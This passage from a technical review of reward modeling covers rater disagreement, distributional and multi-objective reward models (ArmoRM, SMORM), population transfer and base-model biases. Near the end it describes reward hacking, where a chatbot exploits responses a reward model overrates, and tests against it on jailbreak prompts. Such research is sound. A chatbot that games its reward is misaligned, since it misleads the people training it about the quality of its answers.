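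Majority labels explain part of this failure, because they hide whether a vote was unanimous or close. But training on every individual choice did not solve the problem, because it made the model less confident even about pairs that annotators agreed on. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average probability it gave to the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. A later paper, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), also found that training on vote shares instead of majority labels shrinks score gaps. Even if a model shrank only the contested gaps, a small gap would still be ambiguous, because it could mean either that nobody cares or that people care a lot and disagree.

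Scores for individual responses can also be less reliable when people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.33 between reward model scores and average human ratings. Across subsets of the responses that pairs of raters disagreed about most, the correlation ranged from 0.34 down to about zero. Average ratings of disputed responses may bunch near the middle of the scale, which would lower the correlation even if the models were no worse at judging those responses.

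### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the model has two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describe a bell curve of scores. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is then

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. In the other version, the model has ten outputs, which give the probabilities of ten evenly spaced scores. In both cases, the spread is meant to capture disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

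The main experiment used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The models were trained on both kinds of label, but their input didn't include which standard applied to each pair. At first, they could still infer the standard from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

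The models were tested on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one. A cautious variant ranked each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores instead of the mean.

| Model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
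| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread didn't help by itself. When they ranked responses by the mean, both versions chose the harmful response more often than the single-score model did. Ranking cautiously reduced the errors, and the best cautious model got 25 of the 187 pairs wrong, compared with 47 for the single-score model. The cautious bell-curve model got 38 wrong, a much smaller improvement for a test of this size.

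The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in scores the text explained. For the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both, so it was lower when the standards were mixed. But the ten-score version also got 0.53 when trained on harmlessness labels alone. A low share therefore doesn't prove that the labels mix standards, and only comparisons within one version are very informative.

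The bell-curve version did much worse with real raters than in this experiment, which had two known standards and many machine-made labels. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it identified contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.55 and 0.57, respectively, and its pairwise accuracy was 53% and 57%. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same individual choices reached 65% and 68%. The team then changed the training to use ties and the strength of each preference, and to allow for raters judging similar responses alike. This raised accuracy to 66% and 68%, and AUROC to 0.62 and 0.58. Much of the original method's weakness therefore came from how it was trained, but even the improved version only weakly separated contested pairs from agreed ones.

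The size of the spread is also hard to estimate from pairwise choices because, as Fang and colleagues point out, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. They fix the scale by adding a rough quality label to each response, such as good, normal or bad. Among models trained on MultiPref, Bradley–Terry was 71.7% accurate on the RewardBench benchmark, the ordinary bell-curve model 73.2%, and a bell-curve model with quality labels from a DeepSeek language model 80.4%. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the labelled version scored 58.2% and Bradley–Terry 59.3%. The labels also gave the model new information about quality, so the gain on RewardBench may not come from a better estimate of the spread.

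A bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent the two-type example, which needs two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by adapting diffusion, a method best known for generating images. The model refines random noise into a score, and repeating this many times gives a distribution that can take any shape. On HelpSteer2, the predicted helpfulness scores had several peaks for 37.6% of responses on which raters nearly agreed and 63.2% of those with both high and low ratings. The model therefore detects some disagreement, but it also often predicts separate camps where raters nearly agreed. For other models, according to *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), predicted and actual variation in ratings are moderately correlated, but the models often underestimate how strongly people oppose each other.

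Even a perfectly estimated spread would not show which users prefer which response. In the two-type example, if each user's values for y₁ and y₂ average zero, type A values y₁ at 0.5 and y₂ at −0.5, while type B values them at −1.5 and 1.5. Each response's values have a standard deviation of 0.92 across users. That spread is a good reason to ask the user a question, get more ratings or leave the pair out of training. But it is the same whether the user is type A or type B, so it gives the chatbot no reason to treat them differently.

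*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) shows the difference in a simulated robot task where two groups of users wanted the robot to reach different goals. Distributional preference learning gave both goals widely spread scores. A model that also received information about the user recovered each group's scores.

### When one answer has to serve everyone

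When users disagree, a company sometimes needs a compromise rather than a different answer for each person. It may not know who is asking, or may want the same standard of truth or safety for everyone. Shirali and colleagues argue that the right target in such cases is the average of users' scores. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average gives a ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary features of the scale, such as where each user's zero lies. Equal weights are the natural default.

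This argument supports a single score, but not the one that Bradley–Terry training produces. With 70% type A, y₂ has the higher average utility, but the pooled model picks y₁. The difference can be small in practice. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user who liked long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on their pooled choices agreed with the average score on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%, but it requires a judgment from every type on each pair.

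Averaging utility also requires comparing how much different people care. In the example, the evidence that type B users care three times as much is that they choose more consistently, but a person can be perfectly consistent about something trivial. Some people would reject the average even with perfect measurements. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that puts more weight on the worst-off users would select the first. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want such a rule, and they regard the choice as a social question rather than a purely technical one.

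## How the raters and the learned features limit transfer

A reward model could learn its raters' average preference perfectly and still predict badly for new users, because the raters were too few or wanted different things. The model's features, which are the numbers in its final internal state, can also cause bad predictions. If the features contain no information about a quality that some users care about, the score can't reflect that quality, whatever the last-layer weights are.

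### How many raters are enough

Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss across all users. Suppose m raters each make n choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance of the loss across a single user's choices, averaged over users. B is the variance, across users, of each user's average loss, so it is large when the model suits some users much better than others. The researchers cap the loss and rescale it to between 0 and 1.

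The number of choices per rater, n, divides only W. Collecting more choices from the same 20 people measures more precisely how well the model fits those 20, but reducing the difference between their average and the population's requires more raters.

This example uses δ = 0.05 (so g is about 3.69), W = 0.05, B = 0.02 and a budget of 20,000 choices. The last column of the table gives a rougher but more realistic estimate, 1.96 · √((W/n + B)/m), which treats the gap as normally distributed.

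| Raters | Choices each | Upper bound on the gap | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

With 20 raters, increasing the number of choices per rater from 20 to 1,000 lowers the bound only from 0.171 to 0.167, and even unlimited choices would leave it at 0.167.

The bound is loose when there are few raters. If B were zero and every rater made unlimited choices, the true gap would be zero, but the formula would still give 0.12 for 20 raters. Using 1,000 raters is about seven times better than using 20 by the approximate margin, rather than the twelve times calculated from the bound.

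The formula also applies only to a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. Training picks the model that fits the data best, so the training loss looks better than it should. A second result from Barreto and colleagues accounts for this. If training picks from N candidates, the chosen model's loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most twice the bound above, with ln N added to g. With a million candidates and the same W and B, this limit is 0.07 for 1,000 raters and above 1 for 20 raters. A limit above 1 guarantees nothing, because the loss can't exceed 1.

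For a fixed number of choices, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater. That suits a scalar model, but a model that learns something about each rater needs several choices from each. In the researchers' simulations, a personalised model improved as the number of raters rose from 20 to 100, but they kept the number of choices per rater roughly constant, so the total amount of data rose too.

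According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the human labels behind Skywork V2 came from fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of whom were the model's own developers. If they applied shared standards to questions with right answers, B may have been small and 20 people may have been enough, but 20 is very few for questions of taste. The same team found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial data brought almost no improvement. This is consistent with the idea that more data can't replace a broader range of raters, though the team attributes the result to label quality. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that developers publish little about who did the labelling, so outsiders can't make even this rough assessment for most other collections.

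With several hundred raters, the choice of individuals seems to matter very little. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted one shared scoring rule to each half. On held-out pairs from the second half, the rule fitted to that half was 67.2% accurate, and the rule fitted to the first half was 67.0% accurate. Recruiting more people from the same pool would probably have done little to improve accuracy.

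### When raters and users come from different populations

The bound assumes that developers draw raters at random from the population of users. If they don't, adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of the average for the wrong population.

Eldagla and colleagues directly tested transfer from one population to another. They kept the features of an earlier Skywork model fixed and fitted new last-layer weights to the choices in PRISM or Community Alignment. They then tested the PRISM weights on Community Alignment.

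| Last-layer weights | Accuracy on PRISM | Accuracy on Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's own | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Fitted on PRISM | 63.3% | 59.8% |
| Fitted on Community Alignment | – | 70.5% |

Fitting the model to PRISM gained about four points on PRISM and lost about four on Community Alignment. A developer with only PRISM's choices would have served the Community Alignment users better by leaving the model unchanged. The figures come from a single split of the data, but the Community Alignment test had 9,010 pairs, so the loss is too large to be due to chance.

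It is less clear that the raters were responsible. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and in how varied the replies are, and PRISM has about a tenth as much data per user. Language was not responsible, since the researchers kept only English data from Community Alignment.

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs. Each test user had a 65% chance of liking any given property. The researchers varied this probability for the raters but kept the prompts and responses the same. The mismatch hurt a personalised model somewhat and a scalar model much more, and the scalar model got worse as the raters' probability approached 50%. At 50%, the raters are evenly split on every property and their pooled choices contain almost no signal, so part of this decline comes from disagreement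 among the raters rather than from how they differ from the users.

Among real people, a reward model's accuracy can vary a lot by country. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), the open reward model Tülu 3 predicted 68.8% of the choices of PRISM participants in Canada but only 51.6% in Mexico. The figures for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia and Israel were between 61.6% and 66.2%. The Mexican participants' choices may have been harder to predict, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model had learned Canadian tastes rather than Mexican ones. None of the paper's methods for adapting the model got above 53.3% for Mexico, and the best average across the seven countries was 63.0%, compared with 62.6% without adaptation. The Mexican participants also wrote different prompts, and the test included any country with more than 20 participants,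 so some of the samples may be small.

### Whose opinions the scores match

Researchers have also compared reward models with population surveys, which don't require anyone to choose between responses. *Reward Model Perspectives* used 493 questions from US opinion polls and 60 demographic groups' answers to them. For each question, it converted a model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities and measured how close these were to each group's answers.

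How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on which model it was, but the seven models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 across income groups but only 0.05 across citizenship groups. The models most closely matched people from the American South who had less formal education.

Part of the shared ranking may reflect how divided each group is rather than which opinions the models score highly. A model that gives every answer almost the same score produces nearly equal probabilities, which will resemble the answers of any evenly divided group. The models are also old, and most of the data date from 2024.

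In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that newer models, including two from Skywork, strongly preferred secular values. They had GPT-4o write replies that expressed opposite values in several styles, then had six models choose between them. Without information about the user, the models tended to choose secular replies and verbose, confident ones. Of about 94,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll, 54% fell on the traditional side of the traditional-secular scale. A secular default would therefore suit many people badly, at least on questions where these values matter.

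Neither result shows whether the leanings came from the raters or from the language model that the developers started with.

### What a model that ignores raters leaves out

Training on pooled choices can limit which features the model learns. Suppose most raters like long answers and most like formal ones. Length plus formality then predicts the pooled choices well, so the model's final internal state needs to represent only that sum. A new user who likes long, informal answers needs length minus formality, and no weighting of the sum can produce it.

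Barreto and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained a scalar model with 2 billion parameters on the choices of 60 simulated raters. Then, for each of 500 new users, they re-fitted only the last layer, using ten of that user's choices. They compared the result with a model whose training data identified the rater behind each choice, and which had learned features meant to be reweighted for each user.

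| Model | Accuracy on new users |
|---|---|
| Scalar model, no adaptation | 62.6 ± 2.5% |
| Scalar model, last layer re-fitted to each user | 62.9 ± 1.8% |
| Features learned with rater identities, reweighted for each user | 70.5 ± 1.8% |

The margins are 99% confidence intervals over five runs. Re-fitting the last layer brought essentially no improvement. The researchers concluded that features learned without distinguishing raters can't capture how a population varies.

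The re-fitted layer may also have done worse because it had 1,024 weights for each user, while the other model had 32, and ten choices are very few for estimating 1,024 weights. The researchers also used the same small learning rate for both without tuning it extensively, so the re-fitted layer's weights may not have changed enough. Compressing the scalar model's features to 32 numbers before re-fitting would be a fairer test. In another experiment, the researchers simulated users with existing reward models, collecting 50 choices from each. The model with rater identities did better than the re-fitted one in some cases and about the same in others.

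Eldagla and colleagues fitted weights to each simulated user and reached 91% accuracy with Skywork's features, which also came from training that ignored who the raters were. This result need not contradict the reading above, because the researchers built those users' tastes out of directions in Skywork's own internal state, so the features were sufficient by design. The users in the other experiment cared about properties such as the proportion of vowels, which the researchers computed from the text without using the network. Real users' tastes could resemble either kind.

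The Community Alignment result is better evidence about real people because humans made the choices. New weights on Skywork's unchanged features predicted 70.5% of those choices correctly, up from 63.6% with the original weights, so the features contained useful information that Skywork's own last layer had not used. But the gain came from what the raters had in common, so it doesn't show whether the features also contain what is needed to predict individual users' choices.

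Features also depend on the prompt, because the network reads the prompt and response together. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models on pairs of actions, one morally acceptable and one not. A 70-billion-parameter model chose correctly in only 39.4% of cases when the prompt was a generic question, but in 99.6% when the prompt gave instructions for the task. Poor accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can't represent a distinction.

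This suggests describing the user in the prompt, but stating the user's demographic group doesn't seem to be enough. *Reward Model Perspectives* tried three ways of stating a person's group and found only small effects, and most models matched the group better when the prompt left it out. Ghate and colleagues had more success stating preferences directly. Their best models chose correctly more than 99% of the time when the prompt contained only the relevant preferences, although the test included only examples that GPT-4.1 had gotten right under those conditions. When the prompt contained a full profile of about 200 statements on values plus the user's style preferences, the best models scored below 75%. Much of the difficulty seems to be in identifying which facts about a user matter for a given question.

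### Preferences inherited from the base model

Two reward models trained on the same choices can still reward different values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They studied ten leading models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. In earlier work with the same method, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same choices, scored "Freedom" highest.

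The researchers used an established list of words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", and about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate, and even Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words before any training on human choices.

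To test how easily training removes such a bias, the team trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

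Few developers who retrain a model for their own users will have 100,000 comparisons. Xu and colleagues had at most 4,500. Even a larger dataset may not always be enough. Some published models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a clear gap, although their training method deliberately preserved the original model's ability to generate text and may also have preserved its leanings.

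One-word answers are very different from the responses users normally compare, and the researchers didn't measure how often a reward model mispredicts a person's choices because of its base model. The bias may matter a lot for advice about careers or family but very little for questions about code.

Language may have a similar effect. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a Skywork model built on Qwen scored responses most consistently across languages when the prompt was in Chinese, while two models built on Llama and Gemma tended to be most consistent with English prompts. The paper suggests that this pattern follows the main language of each base model's training text. But the Skywork model was also trained on different preference data from the other two, so the base model may not be the only cause.

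### High scores on one benchmark

Features can also fit one set of prompts and responses too closely. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley–Terry models from two sizes of Qwen3. They compared these on the RewardBench and RM-Bench benchmarks with the original language models, which judged responses by following a prompt. In RM-Bench, the better answer has the more elaborate presentation in easy pairs, while the worse answer has it in hard pairs.

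| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 78.1 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, Bradley–Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 | 84.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 81.9 | 73.2 | 81.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, Bradley–Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 56.2 |
| Skywork 8B (Llama) | 92.5 | 70.1 | 89.0 | 46.6 |

Training raised accuracy on RewardBench by eight points at both sizes but slightly lowered it on RM-Bench. Jian and colleagues interpret both this result and Skywork's drop from 92.5% to 70.1% as overfitting.

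The drop alone is weak evidence. RM-Bench is harder for most models, and two general language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, also lost 18 and 24 points. The researchers note that Skywork's training data may overlap with the benchmarks. The Qwen3 comparison is more convincing because both versions start from the same model. However, the prompted version gave its judgments as text, and RM-Bench includes maths and code, so part of the difference may arise because the other version could not reason in writing.

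Training made both Qwen3 models about five points better on easy pairs, where presentation favoured the right answer, and seven to nine points worse on hard pairs, where it favoured the wrong one. Skywork did worse than chance on the hard pairs. The scalar models seem to have learned to rely on elaborate presentation. This works if the test responses resemble the training ones, but it would produce systematic errors for a user who prefers short, plain answers.

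A high RewardBench score is also a poor guide to some social biases. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the score correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on questions about safety, morality and ethics that had agreed answers. Its correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender. With only 24 models, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but there is no sign that models with higher scores are better at avoiding gender stereotypes.

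### Separating the raters from the features

The strongest evidence that the raters' choices matter comes from two sets of weights that Eldagla and colleagues tested on Community Alignment. Both used the same features, so the features can't explain why one set was 10.7 points more accurate. A shortage of raters probably doesn't explain it either, because PRISM supplied more than 1,000. The gap probably comes from differences in who the raters were, what they asked and which replies they saw. One set of weights for everybody reached 70.5% accuracy, so the features allow at least that much. The remaining errors could come from missing features, disagreement or careless choices.

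Christian and colleagues made the opposite comparison, keeping the raters' choices fixed and changing the base model. The raters therefore can't explain the differences the study found, but those differences were in how the models rank words. The base model may also affect accuracy, as it seemed to when Ma and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama on the same choices.

It is less certain that features suffer because training ignored who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues found the advantage of almost eight points with simulated users, and the difference in the number of weights could explain some of it. For real people, there is stronger evidence that developers need choices from people and prompts like those they will serve than that they need to record who made each choice.

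A cleaner experiment would have two populations judge the same pairs of responses. Researchers could then train features on each population's choices, with and without rater identities, and re-fit the same number of weights to new users from both populations. If the raters were the main problem, re-fitting on choices from the right population would recover most of the lost accuracy with any of these features. If the features were the problem, accuracy would stay low until the researchers replaced them.

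## Bradley–Terry models with several objectives

A single score for each answer can't rank the same two answers differently for different users. Suppose one answer is fully correct but long, and another is slightly less accurate but short. On a scale from 0 to 4, the long answer gets 4 for correctness and 3 for verbosity, and the short one gets 3 and 1. A user who cares only about correctness should get the long answer, but a user who subtracts the verbosity score from the correctness score should get the short one, because 3 − 1 is more than 4 − 3.

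A model can give each response a separate score for each quality. It can learn these scores from ratings of named qualities, or infer them from comparisons in which raters can also call two options equal or say they can't compare them. Researchers have combined both approaches with the Bradley–Terry model. Neither approach measures how much a particular user cares about each quality.

### Predicting ratings of named attributes

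An attribute model has the same network as a scalar reward model, but its last layer has one output per attribute instead of a single output. Training compares the predicted scores s₁ to s_k with the ratings a₁ to a_k that the response received:

loss = (s₁ − a₁)² + … + (s_k − a_k)²

If the model predicts 3.5 for correctness and 2 for verbosity when the ratings are 4 and 3, the loss is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. This method, called attribute regression, needs no comparisons because each rated response provides its own target. The ratings also fix the zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not determine.

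Developers often convert ratings into choices so that they can train a Bradley–Terry model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that this discards the size of the difference between ratings, so a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 produces the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) observed in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that there was little evidence that either regression or Bradley–Terry was better when the data were equally good. The two methods need data in different formats, so few datasets allow a fair comparison.

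### ArmoRM and its gating layer

The best-known early attribute model is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues released in 2024. They froze the network of an existing Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters and fitted a layer on top with 19 outputs, for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, honesty and safety, using ratings from eight datasets. Because only this layer was trained, the fitting was ordinary linear regression and ran on a CPU.

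To rank responses, ArmoRM has to turn 19 scores into one. The team thought fixed weights too rigid, since safety matters a lot for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and very little for a maths problem. They added a gating layer, a small network that takes the prompt's internal state and outputs 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

R(x, y) = g₁(x) · s′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · s′₁₉(x, y)

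Here g₁(x) to g₁₉(x) are the weights for prompt x, and s′₁ to s′₁₉ are adjusted attribute scores. The scores needed adjusting because most of them rose with verbosity, and no mixture with nonnegative weights could have removed that bias. The team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, chosen so that the adjusted score was uncorrelated with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. They then trained the gating layer with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten collections of paired responses, keeping everything else fixed.

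| Model | RewardBench overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 8B (source of ArmoRM's network) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 86.9 |
| Nemotron-4 attribute model, 340B | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 93.7 |

ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher than the model that supplied its network, although both used the same internal states. As with the Skywork features that Eldagla and colleagues reweighted, the network already contained information that its original last layer didn't use. The comparison doesn't show how much the gating layer contributed, because the new layers also learned from much more data. A scalar Skywork model of the same size has since surpassed ArmoRM, reaching about 93% on RewardBench.

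The gating layer's only input is the prompt, so two users who type the same prompt get the same weights. ArmoRM therefore gives a response the same score for both users, as a scalar reward model would. The verbosity adjustment also applies to everyone, including users who like long answers.

Other attribute models are simpler still. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models from each of 40 chat models, one with the Bradley–Terry loss and one with attribute regression. To combine the attribute scores into a single number, they used a grid search to find the weights that ranked the most validation pairs correctly, then applied those weights to every prompt and user. Their main finding was that starting from the best alternative of similar size, instead of a Llama 3 model, improved results by 3% to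 14%.

A developer can still combine ArmoRM's 19 scores differently. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) simulated changing preferences this way, training chatbots on mixtures of a few ArmoRM attributes and testing them on five attributes, three of which were not used in training. These tests introduce new attributes rather than new people, and the same reward model supplies the scores in training and testing.

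### One network for choices and ratings

Good attribute ratings are much scarcer than choices between responses. HelpSteer2's human ratings cover only about 20,000 responses, while GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback cover about 240,000. Attribute models therefore often rank responses less accurately than scalar models trained on large collections of choices.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, proposed training on both kinds of data at once. Zhang and colleagues presented the method, called SMORM, at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. One shared network feeds two sets of outputs. A Bradley–Terry output gives an overall score r, and an attribute output gives the scores s₁ to s_k. The joint loss is the sum of the two familiar ones, each averaged over its own dataset:

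loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + [(s₁(x′, y′) − a₁)² + … + (s_k(x′, y′) − a_k)²]

In the first term, a rater preferred y⁺ to y⁻. In the second, y′ is a response with attribute ratings a₁ to a_k. The two datasets need not share any prompts or responses. Both terms adjust the network, so the ratings influence the features used for the overall score, and the choices influence those used for the attribute scores.

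After training, a developer can use the overall score alone, the mean of the attribute scores, or an average of the two. The next table compares the RewardBench averages of the first two options with those of models trained on only one kind of data. Training used either 400,000 choices and UltraFeedback's ratings, or 40,000 choices and HelpSteer2's ratings.

| Base model and choices | Choices only | Ratings only | SMORM, overall score | SMORM, attribute mean |
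|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

Joint training improved both outputs in all four settings, and the attribute scores usually improved more. But SMORM had more training data than either of the models it was compared with, so combining the two sources in any way was likely to bring some improvement.

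A smaller experiment removes that advantage. The researchers added up each response's attribute ratings and treated the response with the higher total as the chosen one, so they needed no new judgments. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, joint training raised the attribute mean on RewardBench from 51.3% to 56.8% with HelpSteer2, and from 50.0% to 56.3% with UltraFeedback. Adding the Bradley–Terry loss seems to help even when it adds no information, but the models started at about chance and were still poor afterwards.

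The team also reports that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM outperformed a 70-billion-parameter attribute model trained on HelpSteer2, scoring 89.0% to 88.8%. That difference is well within chance on a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs, and the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 additional choices. It is still impressive that a model a tenth of the size did about as well.

In terms of users, the mean of the attribute scores is no different from a scalar reward model. Each attribute score is a weighted sum of the network's features f, with its own list of weights w₁ to w_k, so

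(w₁ · f + … + w_k · f) / k = [(w₁ + … + w_k) / k] · f

The right side uses the same weights for every user, as the last layer of a scalar model does. In the example, the long answer's mean is 3.5 and the short answer's is 2, so both users get the long one. The researchers' strongest versions replaced the plain mean with a gating layer like ArmoRM's, which varies the weights by prompt but not by user.

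Giving each user separate weights would require attribute scores that measure what their names suggest, and one of SMORM's results is puzzling here. In RM-Bench, the right answer is the longer one in easy pairs and the shorter one in hard pairs. An attribute model trained on HelpSteer2 alone gave both answers nearly equal verbosity scores. After joint training, the right answer's verbosity score was 0.33 higher on hard pairs and 0.30 lower on easy ones, on a normalised scale, so the shorter answers were getting the higher verbosity scores. The team may have reversed the scale when normalising it. If not, joint training had turned the verbosity score into a brevity score, and a user who asked for less verbose answers would get more verbose ones.

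### Results in best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues designed SMORM mainly to resist reward hacking, in which a chatbot finds responses that the reward model overrates. A developer can detect this in an experiment by scoring the same responses with a second, more trusted "gold" reward model and checking whether the gold scores fall while the first model's scores keep rising.

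The researchers trained reward models from Gemma 2B on 80,000 choices collected by Skywork and on part of HelpSteer2. They used these reward models to steer another copy of Gemma on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Unified-Feedback supplied the gold scores. In best-of-N, N went up to 405. In reinforcement learning, the researchers set the penalty for straying from the original chatbot to zero, so the reward model was the only constraint on the chatbot being trained.

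Two existing defences each failed in one of the tests. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, improved gold scores in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-N its gold scores fell as N grew. ODIN, which has separate outputs for quality and length, improved gold scores modestly in best-of-N, but they declined in reinforcement learning, so length was evidently not the only flaw the chatbot could exploit.

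The team also trained a Bradley–Terry model and an attribute model separately and combined their scores in a simple ensemble. The ensemble beat both GRM and ODIN, so the attribute scores were useful. But in best-of-N it did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone, because the attribute model was weak and its errors carried over into the combined score. Such errors are especially harmful in best-of-N because, with hundreds of candidates, the highest score often goes to one that the model greatly overrates.

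SMORM had the highest gold scores in both tests. Using the overall score alone worked about as well as combining it with the attribute scores, so the benefit came from how training on the ratings changed the shared network. SMORM also needs one pass through one network, whereas the ensemble needs two.

With Mistral 7B as the base, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and GRM showed no clear hacking on the new prompts, but SMORM still did better. After reinforcement learning, the researchers also had GPT-4o compare the resulting chatbots on 500 prompts from Unified-Feedback. The chatbot trained with SMORM won 75.7% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 69.5% against one trained with GRM. When the reward models were trained on ten times as many choices, it won 71.3% and 65.7%.

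To explain the difference, the team tracked five attributes of the responses during reinforcement learning. Under the ordinary reward model, complexity and verbosity improved, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence declined. Under SMORM, all five improved. This fits the idea that the ordinary model rewarded elaborate text, but the attribute scores came from SMORM itself, so the evidence isn't independent.

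### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the overall score works so well alone. In words, a response with a high overall score can't have a very low average attribute score. In symbols,

average attribute score ≥ c · (overall score) − ε

where c and ε are constants that don't depend on the response.

The crucial assumption is that the responses people choose also tend to get higher total attribute ratings. Individual attributes may correlate negatively with people's choices, as long as the total correlates positively. The theorem also requires that the features stay within fixed limits and that no feature is redundant.

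The proof replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared loss, treats the network as fixed, and finds the best weights for each output. It then splits each attribute score into a multiple of the overall score and a remainder. The average of those multiples is c, and the limits on the features keep the remainder below ε.

The bound only guarantees a minimum, so a response with a higher overall score can still be worse on the attributes. For example, if c is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, overall scores of 3 and 2 guarantee attribute averages of at least 0.7 and 0.3, but the actual averages could be 0.8 and 1.2. If ε is large compared with the differences between responses, the minimum is too low to be useful.

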